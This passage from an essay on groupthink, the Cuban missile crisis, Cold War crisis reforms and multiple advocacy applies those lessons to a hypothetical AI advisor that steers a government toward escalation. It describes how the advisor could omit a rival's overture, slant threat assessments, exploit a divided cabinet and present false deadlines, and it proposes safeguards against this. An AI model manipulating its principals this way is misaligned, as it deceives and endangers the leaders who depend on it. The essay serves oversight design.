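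Schafer and Crichlow's book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the analysis to 39 cases across nine administrations. Fulton (2010), a former diplomat who reviewed the book, counted 37 variables: 11 for the outside situation, 11 for the group's structure, eight for its process and seven for the leader's psychology. Structure and process again mattered, but only one situational variable was statistically significant. With almost as many variables as cases, some links could easily arise by chance, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the result for any single variable. A government with an excellent procedure can also face a rival without one, and Schafer and Crichlow acknowledged that they had studied only one side of each case.

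### Laboratory studies

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, but they are less realistic. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave 40 student groups a problem about school staff. Some groups were made up of acquaintances and others of strangers, and Flowers had trained each leader either to invite ideas or to press for a particular answer. Groups whose leaders invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members knew each other. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, 52 groups decided whom to lay off. Groups with directive leaders also discussed fewer solutions, and they tended to adopt the leader's choice, although their members privately agreed with it less. Contrary to Janis's theory, the less cohesive groups censored themselves more.

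Other experiments varied pressure and responsibility. In a 1992 study, Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that if the group performed badly, trainers would show a video of its discussion to classes. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but so did uncohesive groups under no threat. Marceline Kroon and colleagues asked students to play prison administrators after a riot. Those who expected to answer for the result found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. A government can make an official answer for passing on an AI advisor's recommendation, but it can't hold the advisor responsible in the same way.

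The broadest experiment on the groupthink model produced the least favorable result. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions with 64 teams of four students in a 50-minute exercise. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reported that the results supported only two of the predictions and that seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, noted that the teams had little time to become cohesive and that their decisions had no real consequences. Rose also called for more tests of the remedies, which have received less attention than the model's account of failure.

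### How much of the model survives

Janis developed his theory from disasters. People who study a disaster can usually find someone who kept quiet beforehand, but similar silence before a success attracts less attention. Aldag warned that "groupthink" can become a label for whatever preceded a bad outcome, and then the term explains nothing. Herek and colleagues partly addressed this objection by rating process and outcome separately, but their evidence came from historians who already knew how each crisis had ended.

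Janis's chain starts with cohesion, but Esser's review found cohesion to be a weak predictor of groupthink in both historical and laboratory research. In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten decisions with a standard description of groupthink. They confirmed Janis's sorting of his own seven cases, but found that the drive for agreement was linked only weakly to cohesion and stress, and strongly to faults in the group's structure and procedures. Defenders of Janis's theory reply that experimenters have measured the wrong kind of cohesion, because students who have just met do not think of themselves as a group. That may be true, but it also means that nobody has yet shown cohesion to be as important as Janis believed.

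Impartial leadership and methodical procedure have better support, both in the historical studies and in most of the experiments that tested them. A government can also change both by issuing instructions, whereas it can do little about how much its ministers like each other.

### Advisers too divided to decide

Groups can also fail because they disagree too much. Mintz and Wayne called this polythink in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*. Members see the problem so differently that they fight, leak to the press, settle for a weak compromise or make no decision. Mintz and Wayne placed polythink at the opposite end of a scale from groupthink, with good decision-making in between. When the Obama administration planned its withdrawal from Iraq, it chose a 19-month timetable, between the 23 months it had inherited from the military and the 16 it had promised. Mintz and Wayne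 attributed this choice mainly to the need to balance the two camps. In 2009 disagreement over whether and how to talk to Iran left containment as the default policy.

Their evidence consists largely of case studies and has some of the same weaknesses as Janis's. But the possibility matters when designing safeguards, because most of Janis's remedies increase disagreement, and in a nuclear crisis paralysis can be as dangerous as haste. Once State A has announced an automatic response, for example, a cabinet that cannot agree to withdraw it in effect leaves it in place.

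A steering advisor can also exploit a divided cabinet. If half the ministers want only patrols and the other half want a strike, the advisor's preferred public deadline looks like a reasonable compromise. Mintz and Wayne recommended advisors who agree on the overall goal but differ on how to reach it. State A's cabinet could apply this by agreeing in writing on what would count as a satisfactory end to the dispute before it considers any option.

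### Applying the remedies to an AI advisor

Aldag and Fuller pointed out that the groupthink model usually assumes that everyone in the group has the same goal. Many of Janis's remedies are therefore meant to get honest members to voice doubts they are holding back. An AI advisor that steers the group isn't withholding doubts out of loyalty; it supplies the premises from which everyone else reasons, and people who accept those premises may have no doubts to voice.

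Suppose seven ministers in State A have all noticed a flaw in the inspection plan, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 52 per cent. A leader who invites criticism might raise each minister's chance to 30 per cent, which would raise the chance that at least one speaks up to 92 per cent. But if the advisor's summary omits the State B diplomat's question about neutral inspection, no minister knows about the question, so inviting criticism will not reveal it.

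The same difficulty arises in groups of people. In 1989, Clark McCauley re-examined six groupthink decisions. According to Esser, he found only two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, in which members had gone along with a plan they privately doubted. In the other four, they had come to believe in the plan.

Remedies that only rearrange the discussion are therefore much less effective. If everyone has read the same brief, subgroups will probably reach similar conclusions. Ministers acting as critics can challenge the brief's reasoning but not what it leaves out. A devil's advocate has the same problem, and experiments also raise doubts about assigned dissent. A leader who states no preference gives a flattering model no view to echo, which helps against bias, but an advisor with its own goal doesn't need that cue.

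Remedies that bring in facts from outside the advisor's brief hold up better. Separate groups can expose a slanted summary if each starts with the original intelligence reports and has the staff and time to read them. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) describes a similar requirement in Alexander George's multiple advocacy, that advocates of different options have similar resources. Consulting colleagues in the departments could also work, because somebody in State A's foreign ministry probably took the diplomat's call. Outside experts help when they know State B from their own work, but an expert who learns about the crisis from the advisor's brief will only make the brief seem more authoritative.

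The AI advisor's description of State B is one of its best opportunities to push the crisis toward escalation, and a session on the rival's signals addresses this risk. Fulton read Schafer and Crichlow's results as showing that a leader's distrust of other people's motives consistently harmed the decision process, so a brief that exaggerates State B's hostility could harm that process as well as misinform the leader about State B. The staff should collect the signals from the original messages and write the alternative explanations themselves, because the advisor can include a peaceful explanation but make it sound naive.

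A second-chance meeting gives people time to get evidence that the advisor did not select, and lets ministers compare the plan with what they would have accepted on the first day. State A would have to hold it before announcing the deadline on day four, while changing course is still relatively easy. The ministers should also finish listing their doubts before anyone raises them with the advisor. Kennedy let the CIA respond to each objection before the group had considered it, and an AI advisor could produce a persuasive rebuttal within seconds.

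## What governments changed after the Cuban missile crisis

Janis took several of his remedies from ExComm, the group of advisers President Kennedy convened in October 1962. If ExComm's procedure kept the crisis from becoming a war, governments can copy it. But Janis wrote before historians could listen to Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings, and historians have since used them to challenge the favourable account of ExComm.

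### How ExComm worked

Kennedy learned on 16 October that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret until he announced a naval blockade on 22 October, which gave his advisers six days to change their minds without reversing a public position, and many did. Kim and Martín (2021), in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, followed the leading advisers from meeting to meeting and found that on the first evening nearly everyone leaned toward an air attack. Two days later, Kennedy recorded a private note that opinion had switched to a blockade (excerpted in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*).

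That agreement broke down overnight. On 19 October McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the others that he had slept badly and now doubted that a blockade would get the missiles out. Four other advisers also argued for an air strike, according to the minutes (Teaching American History, *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1962). Secretary of State Dean Rusk then proposed that the group stop trying to settle the matter and give the president two complete plans. One working group drafted the blockade plan and another drafted the strike plan. They met again at four o'clock and criticised each other's work, spending about two hours on the blockade and a little over half an hour on the strike.

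The exchange improved the blockade plan and showed that a blockade would not rule out a later strike. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, pointed out that the Soviet government would need time to instruct its ships' captains, so 24 hours should pass between the announcement and the first interception. That morning General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had argued that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike for good. By the end of the afternoon, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and others had concluded that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took particular note of this and firmly supported a blockade as the first step. An advisor that wanted a strike would have had good reason to keep presenting it as an option that would be lost if not taken immediately.

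CIA director John McCone favoured a strike but declined to help draft the plan for one because he also sat on the board that approved intelligence estimates. An AI advisor that both summarises intelligence and drafts options combines the two jobs McCone kept separate.

Kennedy read the plans for a blockade and an air strike on 20 October. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), McNamara presented the blockade by listing its disadvantages first: it would be slow, would cause political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weak. He opposed an ultimatum threatening an air attack as too risky. Taylor replied that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered the armed forces to be ready to strike the missile sites within three days.

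### What the recordings changed

The number of advisers who favoured attack depends on the day and on the kind of record.

| Date | Who favoured attack | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October, evening | Nearly everyone, though Kennedy preferred to hit only the missiles | Recording |
| 19 October | Bundy, Taylor, McCone, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and former Secretary of State Dean Acheson | Minutes |
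| 20 October | Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs; Dillon and McCone now wanted a blockade first and a strike 72 hours later if the Soviets did not give way | Minutes |
| 27 October | A clear majority, as McNamara and Dillon remembered it 25 years later | Memory |

Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, could not find the majority of 27 October in the transcript of that day's meetings. The supposed hawks said little, and nobody lost their temper. One explanation is that memory exaggerated the quarrel. Another, which Welch and Blight called controversial, is that groupthink affected the losing side, and Dillon, Taylor and others kept some of their views from the president. Vice President Johnson, for example, said nothing while Kennedy was in the room but took an active part when Kennedy was out.

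Robert Kennedy's reputation has changed most. His memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, presented him as the leading voice for restraint. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library and the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes, described him as a hawk. *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Stern, quotes Kennedy on the first day arguing for a full invasion and suggesting that the United States stage an incident to justify one. On 25 October he wanted to reconsider air strikes. The minutes of an unrecorded meeting on 19 October show him arguing both sides within a few hours. He said in the morning that a surprise attack was not in the American tradition and that the Soviets needed room to pull back, but by the afternoon he was saying that it would be better for future generations to eliminate the threat now. He ended the day in favour of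 the blockade, so the minutes suggest he was a less consistent hawk than Stern described.

Janis also praised Kennedy for staying away from some meetings so that his advisers could speak freely. Stern found that Kennedy attended every session while he was in Washington and missed others only because he continued his campaign trips to keep the crisis secret. Kim and Martín noted one partial exception on the night of 17 October, when he returned from Connecticut but left his advisers to continue without him until morning. His absence may well have helped, since Rusk set up the two working groups while Kennedy was travelling. But it was mostly a by-product of secrecy, so a government that adopted the practice would not be copying a deliberate safeguard.

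The favourable account is weakest on who made the decisions. Kennedy saw the Joint Chiefs on the morning of 19 October, hours before the working groups met. Stern's reading, in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*, is that Kennedy wanted to tell them he would begin with a blockade, not to ask their advice. General Curtis LeMay of the air force compared the blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, but Kennedy did not change his mind. On 27 October he went against almost all his advisers by accepting a secret trade of missiles in Turkey, as Stern recounted in *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. He and Rusk also prepared a fallback proposal through the United Nations that the rest of ExComm knew nothing about. Welch and Blight agreed with Janis that the group had avoided groupthink, but added that this "may have become moot"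 if the president was making the key decisions elsewhere.

Drafting two competing plans did not protect ExComm from errors that everyone shared. McNamara told ExComm on 20 October that Cuba held 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel. Dobbs's *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2008) puts the true figure at 43,000, with 98 tactical nuclear warheads that Kennedy did not know about. Both working groups started from the same intelligence, so neither could correct the other, although the mistake mattered far more to the group whose plan might have led to an invasion. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* adds that no one in ExComm suggested that Soviet leaders might be protecting Cuba from an American attack. Qureshi's *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) argues that groupthink was at work, because members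 shared a false belief that the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, and because the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, for dissenting.

ExComm also did not develop a plan for private diplomacy. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October urging him to try it before any public move. Rusk raised the letter with the group, but nobody formed a third working group to plan it, and two days later the president chose between the two existing plans.

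ExComm's procedure therefore deserves some credit for the first week, when it kept both the blockade and the strike under consideration and showed that a deadline was false. Kennedy's own judgement seems to have mattered more in the second week. A president who wanted to attack could have used the same procedure to plan the attack better.

### Reforms that came earlier

Popular accounts often credit the missile crisis with reforms that came before it. Kennedy had the White House Situation Room built in the spring of 1961, because the Bay of Pigs had shown how little information reached him directly. He also reorganised his military advice that year, telling the Joint Chiefs to consider political, economic and psychological factors as well as military ones, and bringing Taylor out of retirement to advise him personally (Falcon, *Bay of Pigs and Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1993). The order to fit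 nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, known as permissive action links, dates from June 1962.

Kennedy changed how he got advice after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in 1961, but success in the missile crisis the next year convinced his aides that their way of handling a crisis worked. Dobbs argued that they carried this confidence into Vietnam, where they expected North Vietnam to obey the signals sent by carefully measured bombing.

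The later changes fall into three kinds: communication with the rival, control of one's own forces, and the quality of advice.

| Year | Measure | Kind | Problem it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Moscow–Washington hotline | Communication | Urgent letters took hours to arrive |
| 1969 | Washington Special Actions Group | Advice | An improvised response to North Korea |
| 1971 | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents | Communication and control | One side might mistake an accident for an attack |
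| 1972 | US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | Control | Collisions and mock attacks between navies |
| 1981–82 | Special Situation Group and Crisis Pre-Planning Group | Advice | A dispute over who would manage crises |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Communication | No routine channel for technical warnings |

### Communication with the rival

In October 1962 a letter between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could take half a day to pass through an embassy, a telegraph office and a translator. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was a teleprinter line that ran by cable through London and Scandinavia, with a radio circuit in reserve. Each side typed in its own language. Written messages gave the translators time to work and left a record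 that both sides could check.

President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first made real use of the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. In one, Johnson explained that American aircraft were heading across the eastern Mediterranean to help the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israel had attacked. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson replied mildly but moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline had made both explanations and threats easier to send, and nobody can show how the crisis would have gone without it.

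Under an agreement of September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed around the clock, to send the other standard notices, beginning with notices of missile test launches. The centers were never meant to handle negotiations between leaders in a crisis. The best evidence that they work is how much they have been used. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty before Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023. In November 2024, Russia still used the channel to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine.

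A direct line gives a government whose AI advisor is steering it toward escalation a second source on what the rival wants. State B's diplomat could have sent the question about neutral inspection straight to State A's leaders. The benefit disappears if the AI advisor translates or summarises the incoming message, or drafts the reply, so the leaders need to read the full text in a human translation.

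### Control of forces

Some of the most dangerous moments of October 1962 came from actions that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters went up to shoot it down, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. According to Dobbs, the air force took an hour and a half to tell McNamara. Overloaded circuits also delayed the navy's "emergency" messages by four hours. Bernstein found that ExComm hardly discussed the possibility of such errors.

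The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents dealt with part of this. Each government promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to give notice before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Its effect is hard to judge because the accidents it was meant for have been so rare.

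The incidents-at-sea agreement is easier to assess. During the 1960s, Soviet and American warships shadowed, blocked and sometimes struck one another. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It also required naval officers from the two countries to meet every year to review complaints. American naval officials later credited the agreement with a large fall in dangerous encounters, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and one of the near misses on Bernstein's list involved a Soviet submarine captain who apparently came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

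Rules like these would make State A's naval patrols on day two less likely to cause a collision that the advisor could use to justify the next step. Locks and accident rules help less because they restrain people who act without orders, whereas a steering advisor gets legitimate leaders to give the orders.

### Quality of advice

ExComm stopped meeting in 1963, and nobody turned its working groups into a standing procedure. Johnson preferred a Tuesday lunch with the secretaries of state and defence, the national security adviser and, later, the head of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Henry Kissinger wrote in a December 1968 memo to President-elect Nixon, printed in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*, that the lunches had no formal agenda or follow-up. Johnson's advisers passed on decisions by word of mouth, and the departments were often unsure what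 the president had decided. The advisers could talk frankly and act quickly without a large staff present, but they often arrived badly briefed, and nothing ensured that they considered every reasonable option.

Kissinger was arguing for a new system that he would run, so he had a motive to make the old one look bad. But he did list the lunches' advantages, and he criticised President Eisenhower's more formal system for taking up too much of its members' time. He also warned against surrounding a favoured option with extreme alternatives that nobody would choose, a common trick that an AI advisor could easily use too.

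The Washington Special Actions Group grew out of the crisis of April 1969, when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. The administration had set up a committee on Korea, and Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum by the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, made it permanent and extended it to similar crises anywhere. Senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs would review plans before a crisis and advise on policy during one, while other bodies carried out the decisions.

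At its first meeting, in July, the group found that none of the military's 25 plans for Korea covered political consequences, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* (1969). Everyone agreed that the plans should address them. Kissinger reported that Nixon wanted checklists of what each action would require and how other governments would react. But he also passed on Nixon's view that a strike with 25 bombers would do little more political damage than one with three, and said that next time Nixon would probably do nothing or choose something near the extreme. Better staff work clarified the president's options but did not make him more inclined toward the moderate ones.

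The standing group's best-known test came on the night of 24 October 1973, after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to the Middle East alone if the United States would not join him. Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, gathered the group's senior members, and they raised the alert level of American forces around the world. Nixon did not attend. The crisis eased the next day, but historians disagree about whether the alert helped. The episode shows that a standing group can act quickly, and that in doing so it can escalate a crisis in the elected leader's absence.

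Later presidents replaced the group with their own. In 1981 President Reagan put Vice President George Bush in charge of a Special Situation Group, after a quarrel over whether the secretary of state should manage crises. A Crisis Pre-Planning Group of more junior officials was added in 1982 to prepare its options. Both groups met before the American invasion of Grenada in October 1983. Neither prevented a few White House officials from running secret arms sales to Iran outside the system. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, reported in 1987 that officials had handled the sales too informally, with too little review and too few written records. Kissinger had made much the same complaint about the Tuesday lunches in 1969. Bush, as president, moved crisis work to a Deputies Committee in 1989. Presidents of both parties have kept that committee, but each can decide how much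 to use it.

### Why some changes lasted

Communication and control measures have mostly outlasted the governments that created them, while advisory arrangements have tended to last only as long as one president's interest in them. One reason is that a president can stop holding meetings without anyone's consent, but has to end an agreement with Moscow openly, and the other side will notice.

The measures that lasted also involve routine daily work. Hotline operators send test messages every hour, so they discover a broken line quickly. The staff of the risk reduction centers handle notices whether or not there is a crisis. By contrast, a leader can go for years without a proper debate among advisers and notice only when a decision goes wrong, if at all. A leader also has the power to ignore rules about advice, while rules about ships, locks and messages mostly bind subordinates.

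None of the lasting measures involves checking the advice that leads a government to escalate. Nearly all the safeguards proposed against an AI advisor that steers a government toward escalation concern the quality of advice, and reforms of that kind have lapsed most often. A cabinet that adopts these safeguards as good habits will probably drop them within a few years, or skip them in the first crisis that seems too urgent. They would be more likely to last and be used if they had a permanent staff, regular exercises and a written record, and if the armed forces could not carry out certain steps, such as announcing an automatic response, until the required review was attached to the order.

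Such a requirement could do harm if it applied to every decision. Kennedy went around his own advisers on 27 October to settle the crisis, and a rule requiring their agreement first might have stopped him. A binding review should therefore cover steps that raise pressure on the rival, but the leader should remain free to make a concession at any time without the group.

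## Competing independent advisors

ExComm's two working groups wrote rival plans in October 1962, but nobody made the practice routine. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed a way to do so in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He assumed that departments and advisers will fight over policy. A president can try to suppress the fighting by centralising decisions, or leave it alone, in which case the faction with the most bureaucratic weight tends to win whatever the merits of its case. Under multiple advocacy, the president instead organises the fight as a debate, listens and then decides.

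### What multiple advocacy requires

George gave the president three tasks: to make sure someone argues for each option worth considering, to even out the advocates' resources, and to correct faults in the process before they affect the decision. Resources include access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press, and an official who lacks them can lose the argument despite being right. *A Study of Groupthink and Multiple Advocacy in Presidential Foreign Policy Fiascos* (Wilt, 2021) lists two further conditions from George's work: the president's own participation and enough time for give-and-take. Time is the hardest to supply, and George conceded that a fast crisis strains multiple advocacy just when a leader most needs it.

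Pfiffner contrasted how two presidents handled debate over Vietnam. President Eisenhower had officials with different views debate in front of him before he decided in 1954 not to send ground troops. President Johnson, who escalated the war in 1965, discouraged debate, and CIA director John McCone recorded in a memo that Johnson wanted no more divisions of opinion. The 1954 debate still had a serious weakness. George found the advocacy unusually vigorous but judged that none of the participants had an adequate analysis of the situation to argue from.

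George gave the job of running the debate to the president's special assistant for national security, now usually called the national security adviser. This "custodian-manager" helps weak advocates, finds people to argue for unpopular options and opens extra channels of information. George did not want the custodian to advise the president on policy, defend existing policy in public, guard the president's political power or carry out decisions, because an official who does any of these acquires a stake in the outcome. In some accounts of a dispute over a proposed nuclear-armed NATO fleet, McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Johnson, secretly opposed the plan while posing as the guardian of the president's options.

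George studied American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation, and found nine ways the process broke down. Each could recur with AI advisors.

| Malfunction | How it could happen with AI advisors |
|---|---|
| The leader and advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is | Every model receives the same description of the crisis |
| Advisers disagree, but only over part of the range of options | Two models argue about the length of a deadline |
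| Nobody argues for an unpopular option | No model has the task of working out a concession |
| Advisers settle their differences privately and present one recommendation | Software merges several answers into one briefing |
| Advisers agree that the leader must face a hard choice, but nobody says so | Staff see a warning and wait for someone else to raise it |
| The leader depends on one channel of information | All the models read one summary |
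| Only a plan's supporters have tested its assumptions | The model that drafted the plan also rates its risks |
| The leader hears an objection but has nobody examine it | One model's doubt stays in an annex |
| The leader trusts a consensus without asking how it arose | Several models agree because they learned from similar data |

These faults have affected decisions about war. In early November 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and other senior officials feared that General Douglas MacArthur's advance through North Korea would bring China fully into the war. They considered changing MacArthur's orders but did not. Chinese troops then disappeared from the battlefield, the officials' anxiety faded, and later that month China launched an all-out offensive. During the Dominican crisis of 1965, Washington sent an envoy as a second source of information only after it had decided to intervene.

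The American spy flights over the Soviet Union show what can happen when only a plan's supporters test its assumptions. The CIA officials who ran the programme assumed that no pilot would survive being shot down. When the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960, Eisenhower's government claimed that it had lost a weather research flight. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. According to Wilt, nobody had told the National Security Council about the programme.

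### The manager's lack of power

In a comment published alongside George's article, I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution (1972, *Multiple Advocacy*) objected that George had defined the custodian's job carefully but paid little attention to how anyone would get the power to do it. George had pointed to Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's special assistant, as someone with a suitably limited role, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than a custodian would need. An official strong enough to make the departments cooperate would probably have to be close to the president, and would then find it hard to stay neutral.

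Destler also thought George had neglected what happens after a decision, when departments can reshape a policy as they carry it out. He quoted a warning from Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between the advisers. A president may therefore hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose pride is at stake.

George answered in the same issue. Thirty years later, George and Stern (2002), in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, reviewed the accumulated evidence and concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors. They also found that governments had applied the system unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. These findings support George's view that debate is valuable and Destler's view that it is difficult to get a government to hold one. Haney (2005),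 in *Foreign-Policy Advising*, described research by William Newmann showing that presidents consult fewer people as their terms go on and tend to exclude participants from the issues they care about most.

AI advisors would remove some of these difficulties. A leader can overrule a model without hurting anyone's pride, although a minister who has adopted the model's recommendation may still resent losing the argument. Two models can also have equal access to evidence and as much computing time as each needs. But the custodian still needs power over people. In State A, that power would have to include control over which reports each AI advisor receives and the right to show the cabinet both advisors' answers, even if the defence minister wants to show only one.

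### Team B

A competing team can also make a government more afraid. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, persuaded the CIA to let outsiders write rival estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, using the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts. Two of the three panels studied air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually call "Team B". Its report acknowledged that its members took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

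Team B argued that CIA analysts had projected American ideas about deterrence onto Soviet leaders, who in its view wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Some criticism of the analysts was justified, because American estimates in the 1960s had understated the Soviet missile build-up. But the panel also treated missing evidence as a sign of danger. American intelligence had found no working Soviet system for tracking submarines without sound, and Team B suggested that the Soviets might have one that the United States had failed to recognise. Team B also expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about half that number.

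The official estimate that December was grimmer than earlier ones, although participants and historians disagree about how much of the change was due to Team B. The two sides were also badly matched, with Pipes's panel of prominent experts facing much younger analysts when they met at CIA headquarters. George had wanted the custodian to correct this sort of imbalance. Nobody had set up a panel of experts who thought the CIA too pessimistic, and when the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the exercise in 1978, it criticised Pipes's panel for representing only one segment of opinion.

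Whoever chooses a competing AI advisor can decide whether it pushes toward escalation or restraint. An official who wanted a confrontation could commission a second advisor, instruct it to look for underestimated threats and present the result as an independent check. A government can guard against this by choosing its competing advisors before a crisis, based on their record of accuracy. If it chooses them for their outlook instead, it needs both an advisor that looks for underestimated threats and one that looks for exaggerated threats.

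### When a second biased expert helps

The economists Krishna and Morgan (1999) modeled the same problem in *A Model of Expertise*, in which a leader consults two experts. The experts know all the facts and the leader knows none of them, but everyone knows the size and direction of each expert's bias. The experts speak one after the other, and the leader then does whatever seems best.

To apply one of their examples to State A, suppose that the right amount of pressure on State B lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Advisor One always wants 2.5 points more than the right amount. It would exaggerate if the leader took its figures literally, so the leader cannot believe an exact figure. At most, Advisor One can credibly tell the leader which of four ranges contains the right amount: 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100. The leader then picks the middle of that range. Advisor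 One has no reason to lie about the range. If the right amount is exactly 10, for instance, it wants 12.5, which is equally far from 5 and 20, the middles of the two lowest ranges.

Advisor Two wants 11 points more than the right amount. Because of this larger bias, it can credibly tell the leader only whether the right amount is above or below 28. The table gives the leader's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

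| Whom the leader consults | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Advisor One alone | 9.1 |
| Advisor Two alone | 18.2 |
| Both, each aware of the other, if the leader uses both reports | 15.7 |
| Both, neither aware of the other | 9.0 |
| Advisor Two, after an advisor who wants too little pressure | 3.0 |

When both advisors lean toward pressure and know about each other, the leader does best to ignore Advisor Two, because its presence makes Advisor One's reports vaguer. Krishna and Morgan concluded that a second expert with a larger bias in the same direction adds nothing.

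A second advisor with the opposite bias can help a great deal. Suppose an advisor who wants too little pressure speaks first, and Advisor Two may then object. The leader accepts an objection only if it asks for at least 22 more points. Suppose also that the right amount is 40 and Advisor Two would like 51. If the first advisor recommends 40, Advisor Two gains nothing by objecting, because the lowest amount it could get is 62, which is as far from 51 as 40 is. If the first advisor recommends 30, Advisor Two objects and gets 52, which the first advisor likes even less than 40. The first advisor therefore does best by telling the truth. This works whenever the right amount is below about 78, however strongly the first advisor is biased.

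The benefit disappears if both experts are extremists, meaning they would prefer one end of the scale whatever the facts. It also disappears if only the last expert to speak is an extremist. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), added that experts with opposite biases may reveal everything if they can rebut each other in a longer debate.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in a crisis, most importantly that the leader knows each expert's bias. A cabinet would switch off an AI advisor if it knew the advisor wanted a confrontation. Without knowing this, it cannot correct for the bias or choose an opposing advisor to balance it. An advisor that wants a confrontation whatever State B does is also an extremist in the model's sense. A leader can still learn the truth over part of the range by hearing the extremist first and then letting a moderate advisor with the opposite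 bias object, but a cabinet cannot arrange this unless it knows which advisor is the extremist.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Real advisors have incomplete and different information, so a second advisor can contribute facts even if it leans the same way, as Krishna and Morgan acknowledged. The options in a crisis also do not all lie on one scale. Neutral inspection of the ships, for example, is a different kind of proposal, and an advisor of any leaning might think of it.

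Two advisors with opposite leanings are more useful than two that share a leaning, and a biased advisor does less damage to another's honesty if neither knows the other exists. A government should also be wary of assuming that the most capable model makes the best second advisor. *Advice and Competence* (2025) found that in many policy settings a more competent advisor has an incentive to give less informative advice.

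### How often AI advisors fail together

George drew on a mathematical argument that a system with redundant parts can be more reliable than any one of them. The argument depends on the parts failing at different times. Suppose that two advisors each miss a fault in a plan with chance *q*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with chance *q*². If their errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for advisors that always fail together, the chance becomes

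*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10 per cent, both advisors miss the fault 1 per cent of the time if *r* is 0 and 6.4 per cent of the time if *r* is 0.6. The second advisor therefore catches nine in ten of the faults that the first one misses if the two are independent, but fewer than four in ten if the correlation is 0.6.

An error correlation of about 0.6 is realistic for leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies made little difference, as the average correlation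 was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google.

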